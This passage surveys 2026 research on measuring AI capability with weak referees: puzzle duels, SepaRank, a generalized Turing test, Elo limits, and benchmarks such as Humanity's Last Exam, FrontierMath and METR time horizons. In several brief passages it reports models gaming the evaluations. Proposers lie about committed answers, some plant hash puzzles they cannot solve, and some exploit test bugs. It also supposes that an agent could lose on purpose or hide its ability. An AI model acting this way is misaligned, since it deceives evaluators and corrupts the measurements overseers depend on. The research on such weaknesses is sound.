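Their remedy is the Darwin-Wallace distribution. The tester fills an environment with random programs, gives them all an intelligence test, and keeps mostly those that reach a certain level. The next generation is then tested in an environment with the survivors, and the process repeats. The tester doesn't need to be intelligent to do this, but it needs a great deal of computing power. If one random program in a billion passes the first test, the tester has to run about a billion programs to find one. AI companies have since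 trained strong agents for other reasons, and a tester can now use them as opponents.

### Duels with puzzles

In 1535 the Venetian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia accepted a challenge from Antonio Maria Fior. Each left thirty problems with a notary, and whoever solved more of the other's problems within fifty days would win. Tartaglia solved all thirty and Fior solved none. Tartaglia had found a general method for cubic equations, but a referee could check the answers without knowing it. For example, to confirm that x = 2 solves x³ + 6x = 20, the referee only has to add 8 and 12.

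Henniger and Poesia (2026), in *The Token Games*, revived these duels for 18 language models. A puzzle is a short function in the programming language Python that returns true or false, and a solution is any input for which it returns true. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer writes a function and submits a solution.
2. The referee runs the function on that solution. If the result isn't true, the solver gets a point and the round ends.
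3. Otherwise, the solver sees the function, but not the solution, and submits an input of its own.
4. The referee runs the function again. The proposer gets a point if the solver's input fails, and the round is a draw if it works.

A duel lasts 14 rounds, with the models taking turns as proposer. Every pair of models fought six duels. Running the models for the tournament cost about $2,400.

Henniger and Poesia fixed Claude Haiku 4.5's rating at 1,000. On that scale, GPT-5.4 came first with 1,746, GPT-5.5 second with 1,445, and the much older GPT-4o last with 135. The order agreed fairly well with results from tests written by people. The rank correlation was 0.84 with the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI and 0.69 with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. When Henniger and Poesia treated the results as three separate tournaments, the three rankings correlated at 0.95. This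 is good evidence that a referee that can only run short programs can rank models far more capable than itself.

The ratings also depended on computing power. GPT-5.5 scored 739 with its reasoning effort set to low, about 700 points below its usual rating. Much of the drop came from the puzzles it wrote, because two thirds of the solutions it submitted with them were wrong.

A proposer can also win by planting an answer that it could not have found itself. Hash functions, which scramble an input in a way that is hard to reverse, appeared in 48 percent of GPT-5.4's puzzles. When Henniger and Poesia later gave each model its own valid puzzles again, without its notes, GPT-5.4 failed to solve 17 percent of its own. The two rightly treat the puzzles that nobody solved as difficult, but GPT-5.4 earned some of its points with puzzles that it couldn't solve either. A referee could prevent this by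 counting only puzzles that a fresh copy of the proposer can solve.

*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) ran a contest closer to Tartaglia's, in which 19 models each wrote 30 mathematics problems and attempted everyone else's. A formula like Elo's treated each attempt as a match between a model and a problem, so the problems got ratings too. GPT-5.4 was the best solver and Gemini 3.1 Pro the best author. Thirty-nine percent of the valid problems were solved by every solver, so those problems didn't separate the models. But stronger newcomers made the test harder. Of the problems written by the two newest models, 28 percent were missed by at least one of the three previous leaders, compared with 8 percent of the problems by other models.

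MathDuels uses a strong referee. An author can pose an ambiguous problem or get its own answer wrong, so whenever a solver disagrees with the author, a verifier decides whether the problem makes sense and which answer is right. The verifier was GPT-5.4, the best solver in the contest. Xu and colleagues repeated the check with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 414 problems, and the two verifiers agreed on whether to keep a problem in 97.5 percent of cases. They chose different answers on two problems, and each was wrong once. But they were the two highest-rated contestants, so we can't infer from their agreement how well a weaker verifier would do.

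### SepaRank, a contest without a judge

Many questions have no answer that a program can check. *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) proposes a contest that can include such questions because nobody has to decide what the right answer is.

Their post *how to measure intelligence beyond human scale* explains why they don't want a judge. A model used as a judge would have to be at least as capable as the contestants, and hard to manipulate. Even a model that solves problems well may judge badly, for example by favouring models from its own family or being influenced by style. Requiring the proposer to write down an answer in advance isn't enough, because the proposer can ask "What number am I thinking of?", or multiply two large primes and ask for the factors. In both cases the proposer wins because it knows something the solver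 doesn't, not because it reasons better.

In their protocol, SepaRank, a round works as follows:

1. The proposer asks a yes-or-no question and commits to one of the two answers.
2. Each solver reports a probability that the proposer committed to "yes".
3. The proposer's reward is the variance of these probabilities, so it earns more when the solvers disagree more.
4. Each solver's penalty is the squared difference between its probability and the committed answer, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0.

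Suppose five solvers report 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and the proposer has committed to "yes". The referee only has to calculate the proposer's reward and each solver's penalty. The reward is the variance of the reports, 0.112. The penalty is 0.01 for each solver that reported 0.9 and 0.81 for the one that reported 0.1. A solver that always reports 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 every time.

The scheme discourages questions about private information. Sensible solvers who can't know the answer will all report 0.5, so the variance of their reports is zero and the proposer earns nothing. The proposer also earns nothing from a planted factoring problem, unless some solvers can factor the number and others can't.

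A proposer can also magnify a small difference between solvers by combining many questions into one. If one solver is 99 percent sure of each of twenty independent statements and another is 90 percent sure, the first should be 82 percent sure that all twenty are true and the second 12 percent sure. The group considers this a legitimate way to make a challenge harder.

SepaRank ranked 11 models in 10 games of 20 rounds each. Every model proposed once per round, and five of the others answered. In one version, the proposers wrote questions in English, and in the other they wrote short programs and committed to an output. GPT-5.5 came first and GPT-5.4 second in both versions, and GPT-4o mini came last. The scores correlated at 0.94 with the models' average results on ordinary benchmarks.

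That correlation is encouraging but imprecise. For a correlation of 0.94 among 11 models, the usual formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.78 to 0.98. The individual scores also had wide confidence intervals, especially in the English version, where many neighbouring models were statistically indistinguishable. The researchers ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, and they suspect that this is why two of the Chinese models did badly. Agreement with human-written benchmarks can confirm the method only in the range where those benchmarks still work, and SepaRank is meant for models beyond that range.

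A more serious problem is that proposers did better by lying. In the program version, 13 percent of their commitments didn't match what the program returned, and these earned 2.4 times as much as the honest ones, perhaps because some solvers worked out the program's output while others expected a trick. GPT-5.5 was the highest scorer and the least honest proposer. The referee could cancel every round with a false commitment in the program version, because it runs the programs anyway, but it can't do this for questions in English.

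Some questions split the solvers without testing what we would normally call intelligence. One proposer asked, "Is your player name one of the following five names", and listed five of the contestants' pseudonyms. Solvers who answer for themselves will split according to whether their names are listed. They should instead ignore their own names and predict which answer the proposer committed to. GPT-5.5 did this in a later experiment by studying the proposer's earlier questions. According to *how to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, understanding the other agents is part of what the contest should measure. That is reasonable, but a high score may then reflect skill at guessing how particular rivals bluff.

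### Passing as the judge

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the imitation game, the Generalized Turing Test, that also requires very little of a referee. The referee tosses a coin and connects B either to a fresh copy of B or to A, which has instructions to imitate B. B asks whatever it likes and then guesses which one it was connected to, and the referee checks the guess against the coin. A passes if B is right with probability at most ½ + ε, where ε is a small margin chosen in advance.

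Ranking agents this way would be simple if the relation were transitive, meaning that whenever A can pass as B and B can pass as C, A can pass as C. It may not be, because A has only shown that it can satisfy B, and C may ask questions that B would never think of. A therefore might not be able to do everything B does, including imitate C.

Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that A can pass as C with a margin of a/r + b + c + d, where

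- a and b are the margins with which A passes as B and B passes as C;
- r is the probability that B, when judging, starts a game within the game, by telling the other party to imitate C and then judging as C would;
- c measures how far B's behaviour as a judge imitating C differs from C's own;
- d is the probability that A does worse at imitating C directly than at imitating a B that imitates C.

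They also assume that B does no worse than chance when it doesn't start the inner game. If a, b, c and d are all 0.01 and r is 0.1, the margin is 0.13. If r is 0.01, the formula gives 1.03, which guarantees nothing because no judge can beat chance by more than 0.5. Mitropolsky and colleagues don't claim that any current model meets these conditions. Transitivity is easier to prove when a single fixed agent judges every comparison.

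Failing the test doesn't prove that A is less intelligent. Suppose every copy of B has the same password in its settings, and B asks for it. However intelligent A is, it can't work out a password it has never seen. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore define a second version in which A may question a copy of B before the game. A can then ask for the password and imitate B perfectly, so the same agent can pass this version and fail the first.

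The test covered nine language models and 2,160 conversations. All but one of the models came out between December 2025 and early March 2026. Each model's score was the average of how often it fooled the others and how often it judged correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 0.769, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.747 and GPT-5.4 with 0.729. Three smaller or older models, Mistral Large, Qwen3 32B and Ministral 8B, scored lowest, between 0.445 and 0.471. The ranking broadly matches public leaderboards.

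The individual comparisons were less consistent. With ε set to zero, just under 60 percent of the two-step chains were transitive. Sampling error probably explains some of the failures, because most pairings had only 25 conversations and the standard error of a judge's advantage over chance could reach 0.07.

### What does a pass prove when the judge is weaker?

Some of the judges were much worse than others:

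| Judge | Recognised its own copy | Imitator | Caught the imitator | Advantage over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 of 40 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22 of 40 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 39 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 of 40 | 0.08 |
| Ministral 8B | 25 of 25 | Qwen3 32B | 2 of 25 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 32B | 23 of 25 | Ministral 8B | 1 of 25 | −0.02 |

Qwen accepted almost everything that Ministral offered, although Ministral had the lowest score of the nine, so passing a judge like this requires very little. GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake and rejected Claude Opus almost every time. But it also rejected most copies of itself, so Claude Opus would pass with a margin of 0.1.

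More questions help only a judge that can use them. Claude Opus's success rate in judging Gemini's imitation rose from 40 percent with one turn to 90 percent with three or more. Gemini fooled Ministral nearly every time, however many turns Ministral had. In another experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen each judged other models' imitations of one another, and neither could put the models in a clear order at any margin above zero.

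So if B is weak, a pass shows only that A can do what B checks for, as far as B can tell. A strong agent even has to hide its extra ability, because correctly answering a question that B would get wrong could give it away.

To show that A is ahead, the referee has to reverse the roles and let A judge B's imitation. The referee can still mark A's verdicts because it knows how the coin fell. This resembles an interactive proof, because an agent that keeps getting the hidden coin toss right must have some way of telling the imitation from the real thing, even if the referee doesn't understand it.

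But that way may have nothing to do with intelligence. Claude Opus caught Qwen in 24 of 25 conversations. When Mitropolsky and colleagues told it to ignore style and identity and test abilities instead, it caught Qwen in only 7 of 25. When they also told it to ask the hardest questions it could check, it caught Qwen in 15. Much of its original success therefore came from recognising how Qwen writes. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warned in 2012 that some unintelligent programs may be harder to imitate than many intelligent ones.

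### What relative ratings leave out

An Elo rating only describes an agent's position relative to other agents, whereas Υ scores each agent separately. Adding 500 points to every Elo rating changes no predictions, so someone has to fix one agent's rating as a reference. Henniger and Poesia set Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1,000, and Xu and colleagues set Grok 4.1 Fast at 1,500. This means GPT-5.4's rating of 1,746 in one tournament can't be compared with its solver's rating of 2,268 in the other, and an agent rated 2,000 isn't twice as intelligent as one rated 1,000.

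If every player improves equally, the ratings stay the same. Testers of AI systems can deal with this better than chess federations can, because they can store an old program and enter it again, unchanged, years later. The ratings then show progress relative to that program, as long as newer agents don't beat it every time.

The choice of contestants can also change the ranking. Suppose A scores 90 percent against B, B scores 90 percent against C, and C scores 90 percent against A, as in a noisy game of rock, paper, scissors. All three average 50 percent and get equal ratings, which wrongly predict an even result in every match. If two more copies of C enter, B usually beats three of its four opponents, so its average rises to 70 percent, while A's falls to 30 percent. B now ranks first, although none of the original three has changed.

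This could happen in practice, because AI companies release many similar models. In The Token Games, ten of the 18 contestants were versions of GPT or Claude. But Henniger and Poesia found no sign that models solved puzzles more easily when the puzzles came from their own company's models. An agent can also lose on purpose, which in a relative rating system lowers its own rating and raises its opponent's.

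The hardest case is an agent far above all its rivals. If it wins 100 games out of 100 against the next best player, we can be 95 percent confident that its expected score is at least 0.97, which corresponds to a lead of about 600 rating points. The results would look the same if the true lead were 6,000 points. Winning another 900 games would raise that lower limit only to about 1,000 points. GPT-5.4 was already close to this position in The Token Games. It solved 98.9 percent of the valid puzzles that its opponents set, and the 95 percent interval for its rating ran from 118 points below the estimate to 213 above it.

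A tester could fill the gap with weakened copies of the agent, for example by giving each less computing time than the one above it. If every version scores 76 percent against the next weaker one, each step spans about 200 Elo points, and five steps span about 1,000. The referee stays as simple as before. But copies of one agent probably share its blind spots, so this ladder may mostly measure how well each version exploits the others' lack of time, and miss weaknesses that a different kind of opponent would expose.

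## Where do present AI benchmarks meet these limits?

Most AI benchmarks use questions and answers that people write in advance, rather than contests or interactive proofs. A program compares the agent's replies with the answer key. The theorems about uncomputable quantities rarely limit these benchmarks, because they don't involve weighting every environment or finding the shortest description of anything. Testers are more likely to run short of experts who know the answers, or of money to pay them.

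### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 public questions on more than a hundred subjects, plus a private set for detecting models that have merely learned the public ones. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, explain how nearly 1,000 experts built the exam:

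1. An expert submitted a question with an answer and an explanation, and several leading models tried it. There were more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions defeated the models.
2. Reviewers with graduate degrees graded these questions and helped to improve them, which left about 6,000 candidates.
3. The organisers and expert reviewers chose the final questions.

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, equivalent to $200 per public question. They also offered co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question they accepted.

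Marking the exam takes much less knowledge than passing it. A small OpenAI model called o3-mini compared each reply with the answer key, allowing for differences such as decimals instead of fractions. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, o3-mini scored 13.4 percent on its high setting, which was the best result when the exam came out. Yet it could mark GPT-5, which scored 25.3 percent, because it had a key that others had prepared, just as the chess tester had a table of endgame moves. By spring 2026 Gemini 3.1 had raised the top score to 44.7 percent, and companies have released much stronger models since.

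The exam's answer key also contains errors. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29 percent of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson, a synthetic element that probably isn't a gas at room temperature. The exam's organisers then commissioned a review, which estimated that about 18 percent of the answers in these subjects were faulty. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up 18 percent of the exam. At those error rates, an agent that knew every right answer would lose 3 to 5 percentage points from its overall score, before counting errors in other subjects.

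The difficulty check probably made such errors more common. Suppose 5 percent of the 70,000 attempts, or 3,500, involved a question with a wrong official answer. The models would fail nearly all of these faulty questions however good their replies were, so faulty questions would make up more than a quarter of the 13,000 that went on to the reviewers. Better models would raise that share by eliminating more of the sound questions but hardly any of the faulty ones. FutureHouse also noted that reviewers didn't have to verify an explanation fully if that would take more than five minutes.

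Human knowledge limits the tester here, as does money to the extent that it buys more careful reviewing. The tester couldn't learn how many tendons the bone supports by using a faster computer.

### What a new set of questions costs

Test problems can be expensive to write even when they don't require specialist knowledge. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) presents 820 problems, written for Meta, that mostly need only widely available knowledge. In one of them, a historian presents a letter dated 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, and the agent should notice that ZIP codes began in 1963. Each problem took about 11 person-hours to write, review and prepare for marking, or roughly 9,000 hours in all. At $100 an hour, that would cost $900,000.

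For 528 of the problems, experts broke the ideal answer down into criteria, typically six. Five fairly small models acted as judges. The most lenient judge's marks were up to 8.2 percentage points higher than the strictest one's. But after Patel and colleagues corrected for leniency, each judge ranked every model within three places of its rank from all five judges together. This is good evidence that weak judges can rank stronger models when experts have specified what to look for. The judges may still share mistakes, which their agreement would not reveal.

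### FrontierMath near its ceiling

The research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote several hundred original problems for it. A program can check the answers, though the hardest problems would take a specialist days to solve. At first the best models solved fewer than 2 percent. Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models had reached 94 percent by September 2026. He had predicted 32 percent by the end of the year, and he was more optimistic than most forecasters.

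Epoch AI's early checks suggested that about one in twenty of the benchmark's problems needed correcting. If errors remained at that rate, an agent that solved every problem correctly would score about 95 percent, and the benchmark could hardly distinguish it from an agent that scored 94 percent. The second agent's score alone wouldn't show whether it lost the other 6 percent to hard problems or to errors in the answer key.

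To check a benchmark's answer key, mathematicians have to rework the problems that the best models miss. In a set of 300 problems, a score of 94 percent leaves 18 to rework, while a score of 2 percent would leave 294. Mathematicians therefore have fewer problems to check as models improve, but the remaining ones may be the hardest to check, and the work is still limited by what people know. For harder questions whose answers nobody knows, the tester could ask for a formal proof instead of writing a key.

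### When the agent corrects the key

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, asked physicists for 50 research calculations with unpublished answers. The contributors often adapted a problem from one of their recent papers. One contributor took about a day to move a calculation from five dimensions of spacetime to four. Chandra and colleagues estimate that another expert without AI would have needed several days, because they would first have to reconstruct the original work. So the problem took less time to set than to solve, but only because the contributor had already done most of the research.

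Two correct formulas for the same answer can look very different, which makes them hard to mark automatically. Chandra and colleagues therefore asked for the formula's value at particular settings and compared the numbers, much as in the last step of the sum-check protocol. But as *PHYRD* (2026) points out, a matching number doesn't prove that the argument behind it is valid.

These are the results when the agents could search the web:

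| Agent | Problems solved | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | $0.75 |

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. They looked more closely, consulted the experts who contributed the problems, and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected their solutions, GPT-6 Astra's answer was right in every case.

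This kind of check takes expert time, which is far more expensive than the agent's. GPT-6 Astra's whole run cost $116, while an expert who charged $100 an hour and spent four hours on one disputed answer would cost $400. A strong agent reduces the bill by producing fewer disputes. With DeepSeek, the experts would have had to examine 23 or more disputed answers, most of which would probably have been the agent's mistakes.

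The agent also makes the experts' job easier, because they can recheck the solutions where its answer differs from theirs. They don't have to be better physicists than the agent to recognise a slip in their own work. But comparing answers can't reveal an error that the agent and the expert both made, or settle an ambiguous question. An automated analysis found that the wording of two problems left some conventions open, so Chandra and colleagues changed the key to accept each convention they had seen in the answers.

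The problem is more widespread in physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade models' answers, and reported that some evaluations were broken and that models scored close to the maximum on leading benchmarks.

The one problem that GPT-6 Astra missed comes closest to the theory. The solver is given a curve and must find a differential equation that produces it, with at most five terms and round coefficients between −1,000 and 1,000. The problem's author only had to choose an equation and plot its solution. If "round" means whole, there are about 3 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose five coefficients, even before choosing the terms, though an agent needn't try them all. The intended solution also involved a play on the wording. No model solved it. Chandra and colleagues expect that more problems like it could be made, but they chose not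 to make them because they wanted problems that physicists meet in practice.

Each agent was also run only once. With 49 successes in 50 attempts, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for an agent's success rate on similar problems runs from 89 to almost 100 percent. Another agent could therefore be noticeably better than GPT-6 Astra without the problem set showing it.

### Questions that nobody has answered

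A tester who has run out of hard questions with known answers can use questions that have no known answer. For *UQ* (short for "unsolved questions"), Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The subjects range from mathematics to history and science fiction.

Since there is no answer key, other language models, called validators, screen the answers. They may check an answer's facts and logic, judge it several times, or try to guess the question from the answer and compare it with the real one. The method relies on models being better at judging an answer than at finding one. In the original study, the best model got answers past the validators on 75 questions, or 15 percent. People checked some of these answers and found a few were right.

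Human checking is still necessary because right answers to such questions are rare. Suppose 25 of 500 answers are right, and a validator passes 80 percent of the right ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones. It will pass 20 right answers and about 48 wrong ones, so fewer than a third of the answers it passes are right. Rerunning the validator removes its random errors, but not the systematic errors it shares with the agent.

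So a weak validator can cut the number of answers experts must read, from 500 to 68 in this example, but its pass rate is not a score. Scoring is limited by what humans know, except on the few questions whose answers a program can verify. SepaRank doesn't need that knowledge, but it only ranks agents against one another.

### Timing people to measure machines

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Its researchers collect or estimate human times for a range of tasks, mostly in software, and run a model on the same tasks. They fit a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's time horizon.

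Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that this figure doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year.

The cost of measuring people rises just as fast. To double the difficulty, METR has to pay for twice as many hours of skilled work, while a tester who hides a seed behind a one-way function only has to add one bit. Rein and colleagues (2025) collected 563 human attempts, totaling more than 1,500 hours, for HCAST, a set of tasks that METR uses. The same number of attempts at 27-hour tasks would take about 15,000 hours, or $1.5 million at $100 an hour.

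METR has had to estimate how long many of its tasks take people. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that contractors could do most of the original tasks in eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) covers 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person at least eight hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of these.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR revised the set, its estimates changed as follows:

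| Model | Horizon with old tasks | Horizon with new tasks | Confidence interval with new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

Choosing a different set of tasks changes the scores, as choosing a different reference machine does. The time a task takes humans is also an uneven guide to how difficult it is for models. Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than two-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily. A model can therefore progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are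 tenfold increases.

Errors in the human times have little effect on the trend. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tried several ways of allowing for them, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons are less certain. If the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The true value of a measured 27-hour horizon could then be 12 hours or 62. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, note that small samples of whoever is easy to recruit are a common weakness in comparisons between AI and people.

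METR cannot set an upper limit on a model's time horizon if the model succeeds at nearly every task. This happened in June, when METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that it would need more hard tasks. Some models also exploit bugs in the test, and METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how one counted such cases.

METR's testers can run the tasks and mark the results, but they don't have enough long tasks or enough skilled people to time on them. No theorem implies these shortages. They are mainly due to a lack of money, though some tasks take so long that new models may come out before people finish them.

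### Work that no program can mark

A program can test whether software runs correctly, but not whether a research project was worth starting. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones.

Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which requires a reward for each attempt. Coding and mathematics suit this method because a program can check the result in seconds. Developers can therefore train most easily on the same tasks that a weak tester can mark with little computation, so benchmarks built from those tasks will tend to overstate what models can do elsewhere.

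METR's latest results support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations that models had designed and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In June, Claude Mythos 5 had shown a similar weakness on an open-ended research task, where it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

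There is also a gap between benchmark results and ordinary work inside AI companies. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours. Public models succeed about as often on METR's checkable tasks that would take a person up to 27 hours, roughly ten times as long. For an 80 percent success rate, Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the task length in METR-style estimates is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. However, Naam converted the METR-style estimates from a broader index of benchmark scores, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in many ways besides how easy they are to check.

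It is less clear that the gap is growing. Naam argues that it is, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. But OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations a year ago and now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

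These results use different scales. A horizon can double indefinitely, while a rating such as "borderline above the bar" has only a few levels and a success rate stops at 100 percent. Kapoor and colleagues are right that the gap is large, but the evidence that it is widening is weak. To settle whether it is, experts would have to score work by people and by successive models without knowing which was which, and keep the same standard for years. The main obstacle is that human judgement is expensive and hard to keep consistent.

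Secrecy can add to the difficulty. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for METR, which had seen it, and readers of the public version have less information still.

For some research, though, the tester does need more computing power. One of METR's tasks builds on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, so a tester can check a proposed method by timing a training run that uses it. Claude Mythos 5.2's strong performance on this task was one of the main reasons METR (2026) judged it substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at verifiable work. But a method that helps a small model may fail on a large one. If an agent proposes a better way to train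 the largest models, the only convincing test may be to train one, which a tester without a large data centre can't do.
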